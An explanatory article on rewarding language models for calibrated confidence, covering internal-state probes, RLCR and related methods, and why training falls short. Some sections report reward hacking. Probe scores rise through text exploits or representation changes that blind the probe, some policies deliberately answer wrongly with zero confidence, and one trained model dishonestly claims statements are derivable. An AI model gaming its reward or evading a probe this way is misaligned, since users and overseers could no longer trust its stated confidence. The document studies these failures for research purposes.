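# Rewarding a language model's internal confidence to improve its calibration

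## What calibration, internal confidence and probes are

A language model's stated confidence is the probability it gives that its answer is right. The model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. Language models tend to overstate their confidence. Their activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, often predict whether an answer is right better than the stated confidence does. A probe is a small classifier that makes this prediction from the activations. In 2026, several research groups used such predictions in the training reward, hoping to produce models that make fewer false claims or report their uncertainty more accurately.

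Suppose a model gets a history question wrong and writes that it is 95% sure, while a probe on its activations puts the chance that the answer is right at 40%. The 40% is the model's internal confidence, and it would have been much more useful to a user than the 95%. In a less extreme, real example, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, asked Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, for the first UK city to be a European City of Culture. The model answered York with 85% confidence, but the right answer was Glasgow, and the probe's estimate was 66.5%. On another question, the model correctly answered Times Square with 95% confidence, while the same probe's estimate was only 73%, so the stated confidence was better in that case.

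Where the probe is better overall, developers could use it to train the model. They could reward the model for stating a confidence close to the probe's reading, or for giving answers on which the probe reads high. Once the probe exists, this reward needs no answer key, and it is a graded number rather than a verdict of right or wrong. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reward a model for correcting its own factual errors, and reported that the probes cost about a ninetieth as much to run as their usual grader, a larger model with web search.

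Training pushes up whatever number the reward contains, so rewarding a probe's confidence score could raise the score without improving the answers. Developers would then have an overconfident model and could no longer rely on the probe to detect the overconfidence.

### Measuring confidence over many answers

Ten invented answers are enough to show the three standard measures at work.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
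|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | right | 0.0025 |
| B | 95% | right | 0.0025 |
| C | 95% | right | 0.0025 |
| D | 95% | wrong | 0.9025 |
| E | 85% | right | 0.0225 |
| F | 85% | wrong | 0.7225 |
| G | 85% | wrong | 0.7225 |
| H | 75% | wrong | 0.5625 |
| I | 75% | wrong | 0.5625 |
| J | 75% | wrong | 0.5625 |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

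$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The last column adds up to 4.065, so the Brier score is 0.41. Lower is better, and this model does worse than one that wrote 50% every time, which would get 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin $b$ by its share of the answers:

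$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

The four answers at 95% confidence are right 75% of the time, a gap of 0.20. The three at 85% are right a third of the time, a gap of 0.52, and the three at 75% are never right, a gap of 0.75. Weighting each gap by its share of the ten answers gives 0.08 + 0.155 + 0.225 = 0.46.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence numbers, not their size. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Four right answers and six wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher number in 18 of them, five are ties, and the wrong answer has the higher number in one (E against D). That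 gives 20.5 out of 24, or 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

So this model ranks its answers well but is badly calibrated. This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so rescaling them without changing the order leaves it the same. Replacing 95% with 75%, 85% with 33% and 75% with zero removes the calibration error on these ten answers, though it would probably return on new ones because the replacement values come from these outcomes. Assigning 40% to every answer would also remove the error, since four of the ten are correct, but the confidences would no longer rank the answers at all.

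| Confidence given to the ten answers | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Rescaled, same order | 0.14 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 40% for every answer | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |

When Xi and colleagues moved a probe from trivia questions to mathematics problems, it still ranked answers well, but its probabilities were no longer well calibrated.

ECE depends on where the bins fall, as Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*. It also depends on the number of answers. Xi and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.015 for their probe on a pool of 10,000 answers, but values from 0.028 to 0.053 on ten random draws of 500 answers from the same pool. A difference of 0.02 on a few hundred answers is therefore weak evidence of a difference in calibration.

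### How to build a probe

A language model processes text in layers, and at every token (a word or piece of a word) each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, each producing 5,120 numbers per token. To build their probe, Xi and colleagues had the model reason through and answer about 10,000 trivia questions. For each response, they saved the activations at the last token before the answer begins, after the reasoning has ended. A second language model graded the answers right or wrong. The probe learns from these grades, so the group checked a sample of 200 graded answers. Simple string matching flagged 34 of them as suspect, and a manual review of those and ten others found one real grading error.

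Then comes the fitting. Logistic regression gives each of the 5,120 numbers a weight, adds up the weighted numbers, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the weights, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ the squeezing function. Fitting finds the weights that best predict the right and wrong marks, with a penalty on large weights to discourage memorising. The language model does not change during fitting.

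Nobody knows in advance which layer works best, so Xi and colleagues tried 1,760 combinations of layer, place within the layer and penalty strength. They chose the combination that did best on a separate set of validation questions, which used layer 24. They then measured the probe on test questions that they had not used to fit or choose it. Researchers also have to choose which token's activations the probe reads. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for most layers, probes that read the activations after the model has written its solution have lower calibration error than probes that read them before. Sarfati and colleagues instead pool the activations over the whole sequence.

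The separate test questions matter because a classifier with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in its training data. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this in *When Words Fall Short* with a confidence estimator. The estimator is a second model with a linear output layer, so it can memorise far more than a probe can. As they trained it for longer, its Brier score kept improving on the training questions but worsened from 0.184 to 0.258 on unfamiliar benchmarks.

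### What a probe shows

A probe that does well on fresh questions shows that a simple formula can extract the information from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on interpretability methods gives the example of a probe that recovers the number of vowels in a sentence with 95% accuracy. The activations contain the count, but it is probably a by-product that doesn't affect what the model writes next.

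To show that a model uses its internal confidence, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its behaviour changes. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues did this at Google DeepMind in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), using Gemma 3 27B and multiple-choice questions that allowed the model to abstain. They averaged the activations from 25 questions on which the model was highly confident and subtracted the average from 25 low-confidence ones. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model answered other questions. Adding it made the model abstain less often, and subtracting it made the model abstain more.

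This is good evidence that some internal confidence signal drives abstention, but it doesn't show that every correctness probe detects that signal. The group built its direction from correct answers only, contrasting the model's confidence in an answer with its confidence in abstaining, both measured from its output probabilities. A probe trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones may well detect something else. If nothing later in the network depends on the pattern a probe detects, training can presumably change that pattern without affecting the model's behaviour.

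### Reinforcement learning on sampled answers

The model being trained is called the policy. For each question, it writes several full responses, called rollouts, which differ because it picks words partly at random. A scoring rule gives each rollout a number. An algorithm such as GRPO, which is widely used, then adjusts the policy's weights to make rollouts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. This process repeats over thousands of rollouts.

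An outcome reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one of four rollouts on the City of Culture question correctly answers Glasgow, the average reward is 0.25, so that rollout gets a push of +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. Stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so Glasgow gets the same reward at 55% confidence as at 99%, even if it was a lucky guess. Pavlenko and colleagues note that such a reward can encourage overconfident guessing.

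If a probe instead supplies scores of 0.66, 0.64, 0.70 and 0.72, the average is 0.68 and the pushes range only from −0.04 to +0.04. But many versions of GRPO also divide by the spread of the scores within the group, which increases the range to about −1.3 to +1.3. With that division, small differences in a probe's reading can move the policy as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

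Xi and colleagues' probe mostly separates questions the model can answer from questions it cannot. It was worse at comparing different answers to the same question. Its AUROC there was only 0.65 on Qwen3-14B, and picking the answer with the highest probe reading worked about as well as a majority vote. They did not use the probe as a reward, but a reward built on a similar probe would depend on this weaker comparison, because a GRPO group consists entirely of answers to the same question.

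### Two senses of honest calibration

A model can be honest about its uncertainty in two senses. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) calls a model factually calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and faithfully calibrated when its stated confidence matches its internal confidence.

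Imagine a model that answers 100 questions, states 70% confidence on every one, and gets 70 right. Its ECE is zero. A probe gives 90% on 60 of the answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% on the other 40, of which 16 are right. The probe's readings are also perfectly calibrated, and they are far more useful, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.5 for the stated figures. The model is factually calibrated but not faithfully calibrated, because its stated confidence differs from its internal confidence by 20 points on 60 answers and by 30 points on the rest. As a result, a user can't tell which answers are more likely to be right.

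A model's stated confidence can also match its internal confidence when both are miscalibrated. If the probe's estimate and the stated confidence are both 90% on every question, but only 60% of the answers are right, the two match perfectly and are both 30 points too high. Xi and colleagues found something similar on multiple-choice questions. When the model gave the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, the probe's estimate still averaged 0.67. Matching stated confidence to the activations will not fix a misconception that the activations share.

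There is some reason to expect a model's stated confidence to differ from what its activations indicate about its accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found the direction in a model's activations that best predicts accuracy and the direction that best predicts stated confidence. The two are nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity below 0.04), so activations can change along one while hardly changing along the other.

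Rewarding agreement with a probe aims at faithful calibration. Its main attraction is that if the internal confidence is itself calibrated, faithful calibration also brings factual calibration. The meaning of "internal" depends on how the confidence is measured. Liu and colleagues use no probe and estimate internal confidence from how often repeated samples agree. A probe fitted to correctness labels may draw on information that the model never uses, in which case its output is arguably not the model's own estimate.

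### How a probe's score can rise

In the earlier example, the probe read 40% when the model gave a wrong answer to a history question. Suppose that training then rewards the model for high readings, and that after a few hundred updates the probe reads 80% on the same question.

The model may simply have improved, as the developers intended when they rewarded it. It may now go over the dates before it answers and get the question right, and the probe detects this.

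Or the model may use a text exploit, giving the same wrong answer in wording that raises the probe's score. For example, the response may become longer and more assured, or say that the answer was double-checked, and text of that kind happened to go with right answers in the probe's training data. A text exploit requires no change in how the model encodes anything, and the same wording would raise the probe's score whoever wrote it.

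The last possibility is a representation change, where the text stays the same but the activations behind it change. The model's weights are different, so it encodes correctness somewhat differently and the old probe mismeasures it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe several forms of this in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*: the property can move to a new direction, disappear from the layer, or remain in a pattern that no linear probe can detect.

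Fel and colleagues also show where the pressure comes from by splitting the effect of a probe reward on the weights into two parts. The first part changes which texts the model tends to write, and it can produce real improvement or a text exploit. The second changes the score of a fixed text, and it is present only if training differentiates through the probe's score. In their runs, the original probe stayed largely reliable when the second part was left out, and in most settings a retrained linear probe could find the property again even where the original had failed. Even without the second part, every update to the weights can change the activations the probe reads, unless it reads them from a frozen copy of an earlier model.

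Activations can move in this way even without a probe in the reward. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model to judge whether a statement follows from a set of logical rules, and deliberately rewarded it for claiming "derivable" even without a valid proof. In ten runs, the model came to claim that nearly every statement was derivable. A probe fitted before training still ranked derivable statements above underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but at its original cutoff it misclassified 55% to 98% of the underivable statements as derivable. In the runs where the model stayed honest or became honest again, the same probe at the same cutoff was still right at least 91% of the time.

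## Calibration rewards that use no probe

Developers can reward calibration without a probe by using the check that marks each answer right or wrong to score the model's stated confidence as well. Since 2025, several groups have greatly reduced calibration error this way. A reward built on a probe has to beat these methods to be worth its risks.

An ordinary outcome reward gives "I don't know" a 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns a higher reward on average. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main reason why models trained by reinforcement learning keep stating guesses as facts.

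An outcome reward ignores the model's stated confidence, so it does not correct confidence that starts too high. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with an outcome reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. When they then asked the model for its confidence, almost every reply was between 90% and 100%. Its ECE was 0.37, equal to its error rate, which is what a model would get by stating 100% every time. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On six benchmarks unlike the training data, ECE rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46 after.

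### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues' own method is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The policy writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The reward is the outcome $z$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus the squared difference that the Brier score averages:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

At 100% confidence, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. At 0% confidence, both earn 0.

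Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,[1 - (1-c)^2] - (1-p)\,c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

In the last form, the term $(c-p)^2$ is zero only when $c = p$, so the policy maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the policy also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 when the policy states 70% and 0.43 when it states 95%. If the policy switches to an answer with a 40% chance of being right and states 40%, the expected reward is only 0.16.

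Wu and colleagues derive the same formula by modelling a user who accepts an answer only if the stated confidence is at least some threshold $t$. An accepted answer scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong. A rejected answer scores $2t - 1$, so rejection scores higher when the user is stricter. If $t$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average score is $2cz - c^2$, which is the RLCR reward written another way. They also tried a more direct method, putting $t$ in the prompt and letting the policy decide whether to answer, but this worked badly. The policy's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold, and it refused too often even when the prompt allowed any amount of guessing.

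### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules, and it might seem that any of them would do. The logarithmic score, for example, also peaks at $c = p$. It gives $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. Adding the outcome reward gives an honest policy an expected

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.5$, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193. A policy that deliberately answers wrongly and states 0% confidence gets a higher reward, 0 + ln(1) = 0, because it is perfectly calibrated, even though it is useless.

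Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this. At every stated confidence $c$, the bonus for a right answer must be at least as large as the extra confidence penalty a right answer receives compared with a wrong one. With the Brier score, this difference is $(1-c)^2 - c^2 = 1 - 2c$, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. With the log score, it is $\ln\frac{1-c}{c}$, which grows without limit as $c$ approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough.

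A toy task tested whether a policy would exploit the loophole of giving an answer that is sure to be wrong, with zero confidence. The policy saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give the invalid answer −1. When the reward combined the outcome term with the log score, Qwen2.5-7B learned to answer −1 with zero confidence on nearly every question, so its accuracy and ECE were both 0. With the Brier score in place of the log score, it kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. The log score caused no collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% with the Brier score. A policy rewarded only for its Brier score, with no outcome term, fell to zero accuracy on HotpotQA.

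As of 2025, the loophole had been shown in theory and on a toy task, but not on ordinary questions with a reward that still rewarded accuracy. Tan, Lin and colleagues showed this in July 2026 in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They calculate that, with the log score above, deliberately wrong answers earn more expected reward than honest ones whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. The Brier score has the same problem if its weight is doubled, because the expected reward for an honest answer becomes $p(2p - 1)$, which is negative below $p = 0.5$. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each reward on a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random, so that some questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them.

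| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Outcome and Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Outcome and doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Outcome and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled Brier term, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if the policy abstains when it is likely to be wrong. It typically responded "Unknown" with zero confidence. The policy abstained on many questions it could have answered, as well as on questions it would probably have got wrong, where some users would welcome an abstention.

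The damage varied widely between datasets. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both faulty rewards drove accuracy to almost zero. On BigMath, also a mathematics dataset, the doubled Brier term did almost no harm, even on hard problems that the model solves only a third of the time. An incentive to answer wrongly therefore doesn't always lead the model to learn to do so. A log score scaled down so that the incentive exists only below about 0.5% confidence caused no collapse on any dataset.

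### The first results

This table gives Damani and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs that contain the answer. The middle rows show results for the policy trained on outcomes alone, with a separate predictor added afterwards.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, six other benchmarks | AUROC, six other benchmarks |
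|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Outcome reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Outcome reward, then linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Outcome reward, then confidence estimator | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and removed most of the calibration error. Its lead over the confidence estimator is small on HotpotQA but clearer in AUROC on the other benchmarks, and RLCR needs only one model. The probe seems to perform poorly here, but it read only the final layer, so we can infer little from this comparison about how well a well-placed probe could do.

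RLCR's results on mathematics were more mixed. It cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 at almost the same accuracy, but the confidence estimator matched that ECE and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. On HotpotQA, RLCR also cut OLMo-2-7B's ECE from 0.38 to 0.09, but Qwen3-8B's only from 0.36 to 0.23.

Most of the gain came from the reward, not the written analysis of uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained on outcomes alone left its ECE at 0.34.

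An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar benchmarks is still large, and averages like this one can hide a lot. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test where every method got about 90% right, the model trained on outcomes alone looked well calibrated only because it always states confidence between 85% and 100%.

Four months before RLCR, *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used another method to keep a model from earning reward by answering wrongly on purpose. The model writes its answer, then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training treats the answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence. The reward can therefore be the log score, with confidence clipped near 0 and 1 to avoid infinite penalties. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%.

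They also trained a probe for comparison, which was much stronger than the one Damani and colleagues used, with an ECE of 0.019 and an AUROC of 0.82 on the same dataset. After training, the model's stated confidence was about as well calibrated as the probe and ranked answers better. On each of four other models, the probe had the lower ECE, by a wide margin on Qwen2.5-3B (0.019 against 0.148). The stated confidence had the higher AUROC on three of them and was level with the probe on Gemma-2-9B.

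The trained model transferred to new subjects better than the probe did, but not reliably. On medical exam questions, its ECE was 0.115, compared with 0.448 before training and 0.210 for the probe. On CommonsenseQA, its ECE was 0.293, no better than before training, although its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

Whether to train the answer and the confidence together is still somewhat open. Damani and colleagues rewarded only the analysis and confidence, starting from a policy already trained on outcomes. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC reached only 0.53, well short of RLCR's 0.69. They suggest that outcome training may leave a policy with too little variety in its outputs to be a good starting point. Later work gives this some support.

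### Why training stops short of the optimum

The derivation shows where the reward peaks, but not that a policy will reach that peak. Most of the 2026 work is about why policies often fail to reach it.

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked at the confidence values that three open models state before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses the model samples, so it has few chances to reward low confidence.

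Take a type of question that the policy gets right 40% of the time. Suppose it states 95% in 99 out of 100 rollouts and 40% in the remaining one. In a group of eight rollouts there is a 92% chance that none states 40%, and then the algorithm has nothing better to compare the 95% with. Wang and colleagues show that the expected push on a confidence value $c_i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar{u})$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of sampling that value, $u_i$ its expected reward and $\bar{u}$ the average reward over all values. In this example the push towards 40% is about 25 times weaker than it would be if the policy stated each value half the time. The policy is badly wrong and learns very slowly that it is.

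During RLCR training of Qwen3-8B, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, and the model kept using only a few distinct confidence values per question. Training had apparently shifted the values it used most to match its average accuracy. The finished model was about 39% less accurate on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, an easier mathematics benchmark, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. However, its AUROC averaged 0.82 over eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model.

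Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the share of right answers on that question and its own outcome (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are right, right responses get a target of 70% and wrong ones 20%, so the targets still average 40%. The fine-tuning data contain the same number of responses at each target value, and the model learns reasoning only from the right responses.

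Starting RLCR from this fine-tuned model cut ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions. Accuracy rose slightly on both, and AUROC also rose. All five reinforcement learning methods tested improved in the same way. Fine-tuning alone brought ECE on mathematics to 0.142, about the same as RLCR alone, but it lowered AUROC on general questions below the untrained model's, so the two stages seem to have different effects.

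The shape of the reward away from its peak also matters if training stops before the policy is fully optimised. RLCR penalises misstated confidence by $(c-p)^2$, which is the same for 20 points too high as for 20 points too low. Tan and colleagues constructed rewards that also peak at $c = p$ but penalise overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. A perfectly optimised policy would show no difference between these rewards. Across three small models, however, a lighter penalty for overconfidence generally produced more overconfidence, and training on outcomes alone produced the most. One of the rewards that penalises overconfidence more heavily also cut accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%, even though it gives no incentive to answer wrongly.

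*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the policy state a second number, its confidence $c_r$ that its reasoning is sound. The reward includes an extra penalty for a gap between the two numbers when the answer is right, and for a high $c_r$ when the answer is wrong. With Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, ECE on unfamiliar benchmarks was 0.16, compared with 0.20 for RLCR, and accuracy was 47.3%, compared with 46.0%. With Qwen3-8B, ECE was 0.17, compared with 0.22 for RLCR.

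These are modest gains, and the new reward is no longer strictly proper. If both penalties have weight 1 and the policy picks the best possible $c_r$, the reward peaks at

$$c = \frac{p}{1 + p(1-p)}$$

which is 0.40 when the true chance is 0.50. A pull towards lower numbers would tend to reduce ECE wherever models are overconfident, as they usually are on unfamiliar questions. Lee and Lee's ablation fits a simple story of this kind only in part. The penalty on wrong answers gave the lowest ECE by itself (0.15), although in theory it leaves the best answer confidence at $p$. Perhaps lowering one stated number tends to lower the other.

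*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) focuses less on calibration than on how people use confidence scores. A company might let a model answer customers only when it is confident enough, and tolerate errors in 5% of those answers. The useful measure is then the largest share of questions the model can answer within that limit, starting with its most confident answers. On three mathematics benchmarks, an RLCR model with 73.1% accuracy could answer only 0.8% of questions within the limit.

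A user may be unable to accept any of a well-calibrated model's answers, mostly because the model states too few distinct confidence values. Suppose the highest confidence a model ever states is 90%, and it states this on 60 of 100 answers, five of which are wrong. The error rate among those 60 is 8%, and the user can't select the better ones because they all have the same stated confidence. A user who needs a lower error rate therefore can't accept any of the answers, even though the model is well calibrated at 90%.

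CARE pools answers to many questions and, for each of several error limits, finds the confidence threshold that would keep errors within the limit. It then rewards right answers with confidence above the threshold and wrong answers with confidence below it. Two further terms reward the policy for using a wide range of confidence values. Coverage at 5% errors rose to 42.4% with no loss of accuracy. With only the two terms for varied values and no threshold reward, coverage reached 16.3%.

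Small changes can sharply shift coverage at a fixed error limit, so 0.8% versus 42.4% probably overstates the difference. The area under the risk–coverage curve, which doesn't depend on a single error limit, improved from 19.3 to 12.5 (lower is better). On a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, coverage on mathematics was 0.7% at the 5% limit and 37.7% at a 10% limit, where RLCR's coverage was still zero.

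Rodriguez and Rohrbach blame rewards that score each answer by itself, because these push every confidence towards 0 or 1. A single right answer does raise the confidence and a single wrong one lowers it, but over many similar answers these pushes balance at $c = p$, where the stated confidence $c$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right. No other confidences would rank the answers better than these true probabilities. The RLCR reward therefore seems to peak in the right place, and the problem is that a policy which states only a few round numbers stays far from that peak.

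### Rewarding certainty itself

All these rewards compare the confidence with an outcome, so they need an answer key. Other methods need no answer key and reward the policy for being certain. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for training with few labels, includes two such methods from 2025. Intuitor rewards self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary. EMRL rewards low entropy, and entropy is lowest when all the probability is on one token.

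The simplest such reward is $R = c$, where $c$ is the model's stated confidence. Its expected value is $c$ regardless of the probability $p$ that the answer is correct, so it is always highest at $c = 1$. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, claiming certainty earns the maximum reward of 1, whereas the expected RLCR reward would be $2(0.3) - 1 = -0.4$.

This kind of training can still improve accuracy, because certainty partly predicts which answers are right. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, the outcome-trained model's average probability for its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, higher than that of RLCR's stated confidence, but its ECE was 0.36. They explain that the model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning, so the answer tokens are nearly certain whether or not the reasoning was sound.

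A policy might answer one question correctly in 60% of its rollouts and another in 30%, with all the wrong rollouts on a question agreeing with each other. If a certainty reward makes it always give its most common answer to each question, it will always get the first right and the second wrong. Average accuracy rises from 45% to 50%. But the policy is now fully certain of both answers, so users can no longer look to disagreement between rollouts as a possible warning about the second question.

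The incentive leads there if training runs to the end, but the model may stop well short of that point if the run is short or the certainty term has a small weight. The formula gives the direction of the pressure but not its size. The formula applies to any confidence number, including a probe's, when the reward doesn't tie that number to the outcome.

### Calibrated without matching the internal confidence

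RLCR and Rewarding Doubt tie the stated confidence to the outcome, but not to anything inside the model. The reward depends only on $z$ and $c$, so two policies with the same $z$ and $c$ get the same reward even if their activations differ.

RLCR's reward gives the policy some incentive to use internal information. In the earlier example, the model states 70% on 100 questions and gets 70 right, while a probe separates them into 60 answers with a 90% chance of being right and 40 with a 40% chance. Stating 70% throughout earns an average reward of 0.70² = 0.49. Stating the probe's figures would earn 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.55, a gain of 0.06 per answer. A policy that always stated 95% would earn 0.43, so it would also gain about 0.06 per answer by stating 70% instead.

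The correction is far easier to learn, though, because the policy only has to state the same new number for every question. To learn the distinction, it has to state different numbers for different answers and sample them often enough to be rewarded. The policy in Wang and colleagues' RLCR run seems to have learned mainly the correction, since its ECE fell while its AUROC stayed flat. Even a high AUROC would not show that the stated number follows the internal confidence, because a policy can also learn to use surface cues, such as how obscure the question is, that predict the outcome about as well.

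## What hidden states reveal, and teaching the model to say it

A reward built on a probe makes sense only if a model's activations hold information about its answers that its stated confidence does not reflect. The evidence for this is strong for short factual questions, but weaker for mathematics and for hard questions that the model answers without reasoning first.

### How far the probe beats the stated confidence

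Xi and colleagues fitted their probe to Qwen3-14B's answers on TriviaQA, then tested it on three other sets of factual questions without refitting it.

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |
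| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.627 | 0.704 |

A second model, Ministral-3-8B, showed the same pattern. Across both models, the probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the stated confidence.

This comparison somewhat favors the probe, because the probe was trained on about 10,000 graded answers and the stated confidence was left uncorrected. The same grades can be used to fit a curve that rescales the stated confidence. On TriviaQA, this alone lowers the stated confidence's ECE to 0.013, as low as the probe's. But on the other three datasets, the rescaled confidence has an average ECE of 0.274, against about 0.06 for the probe.

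The probe might still be picking up surface cues. To check, the group fitted a classifier to response length, number of hesitations, token probabilities and stated confidence. On the three unfamiliar sets, this classifier had an ECE of 0.332 and an AUROC of 0.70, while the probe's AUROC was about 0.8. The probe therefore draws on more than these cues, though it may use other surface cues, such as how obscure the question is.

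How much probes improve on stated confidence depends on the task. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* compares the two on five open models. After the model had answered, the best probes lowered ECE by 0.17 on factual recall and 0.18 on logic, but by only 0.06 on mathematics. AUROC rose by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.07 respectively. Unlike stated confidence, the probes had graded answers from the same kind of task to learn from, so the AUROC gains are the fairer measure.

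The high AUROCs of Xi and colleagues' probe come mostly from comparing answers to different questions. On TriviaQA, its AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.743 when only answers to the same question were compared. With 32 answers per question, at least one was right for 87.9% of the questions, but the answer the probe scored highest was right for only 77.8%. A probe like this can show that a model's confidence on a question should be lower, but it is little help in finding a better answer.

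### Whether models act on their confidence

Kumaran and colleagues' steering experiment was the third of four phases. In the first phase, models answered 1,000 four-option questions adapted from SimpleQA. They recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option and rescaled these probabilities to match the model's accuracy. In a separate prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked it to rate how likely the answer was to be right.

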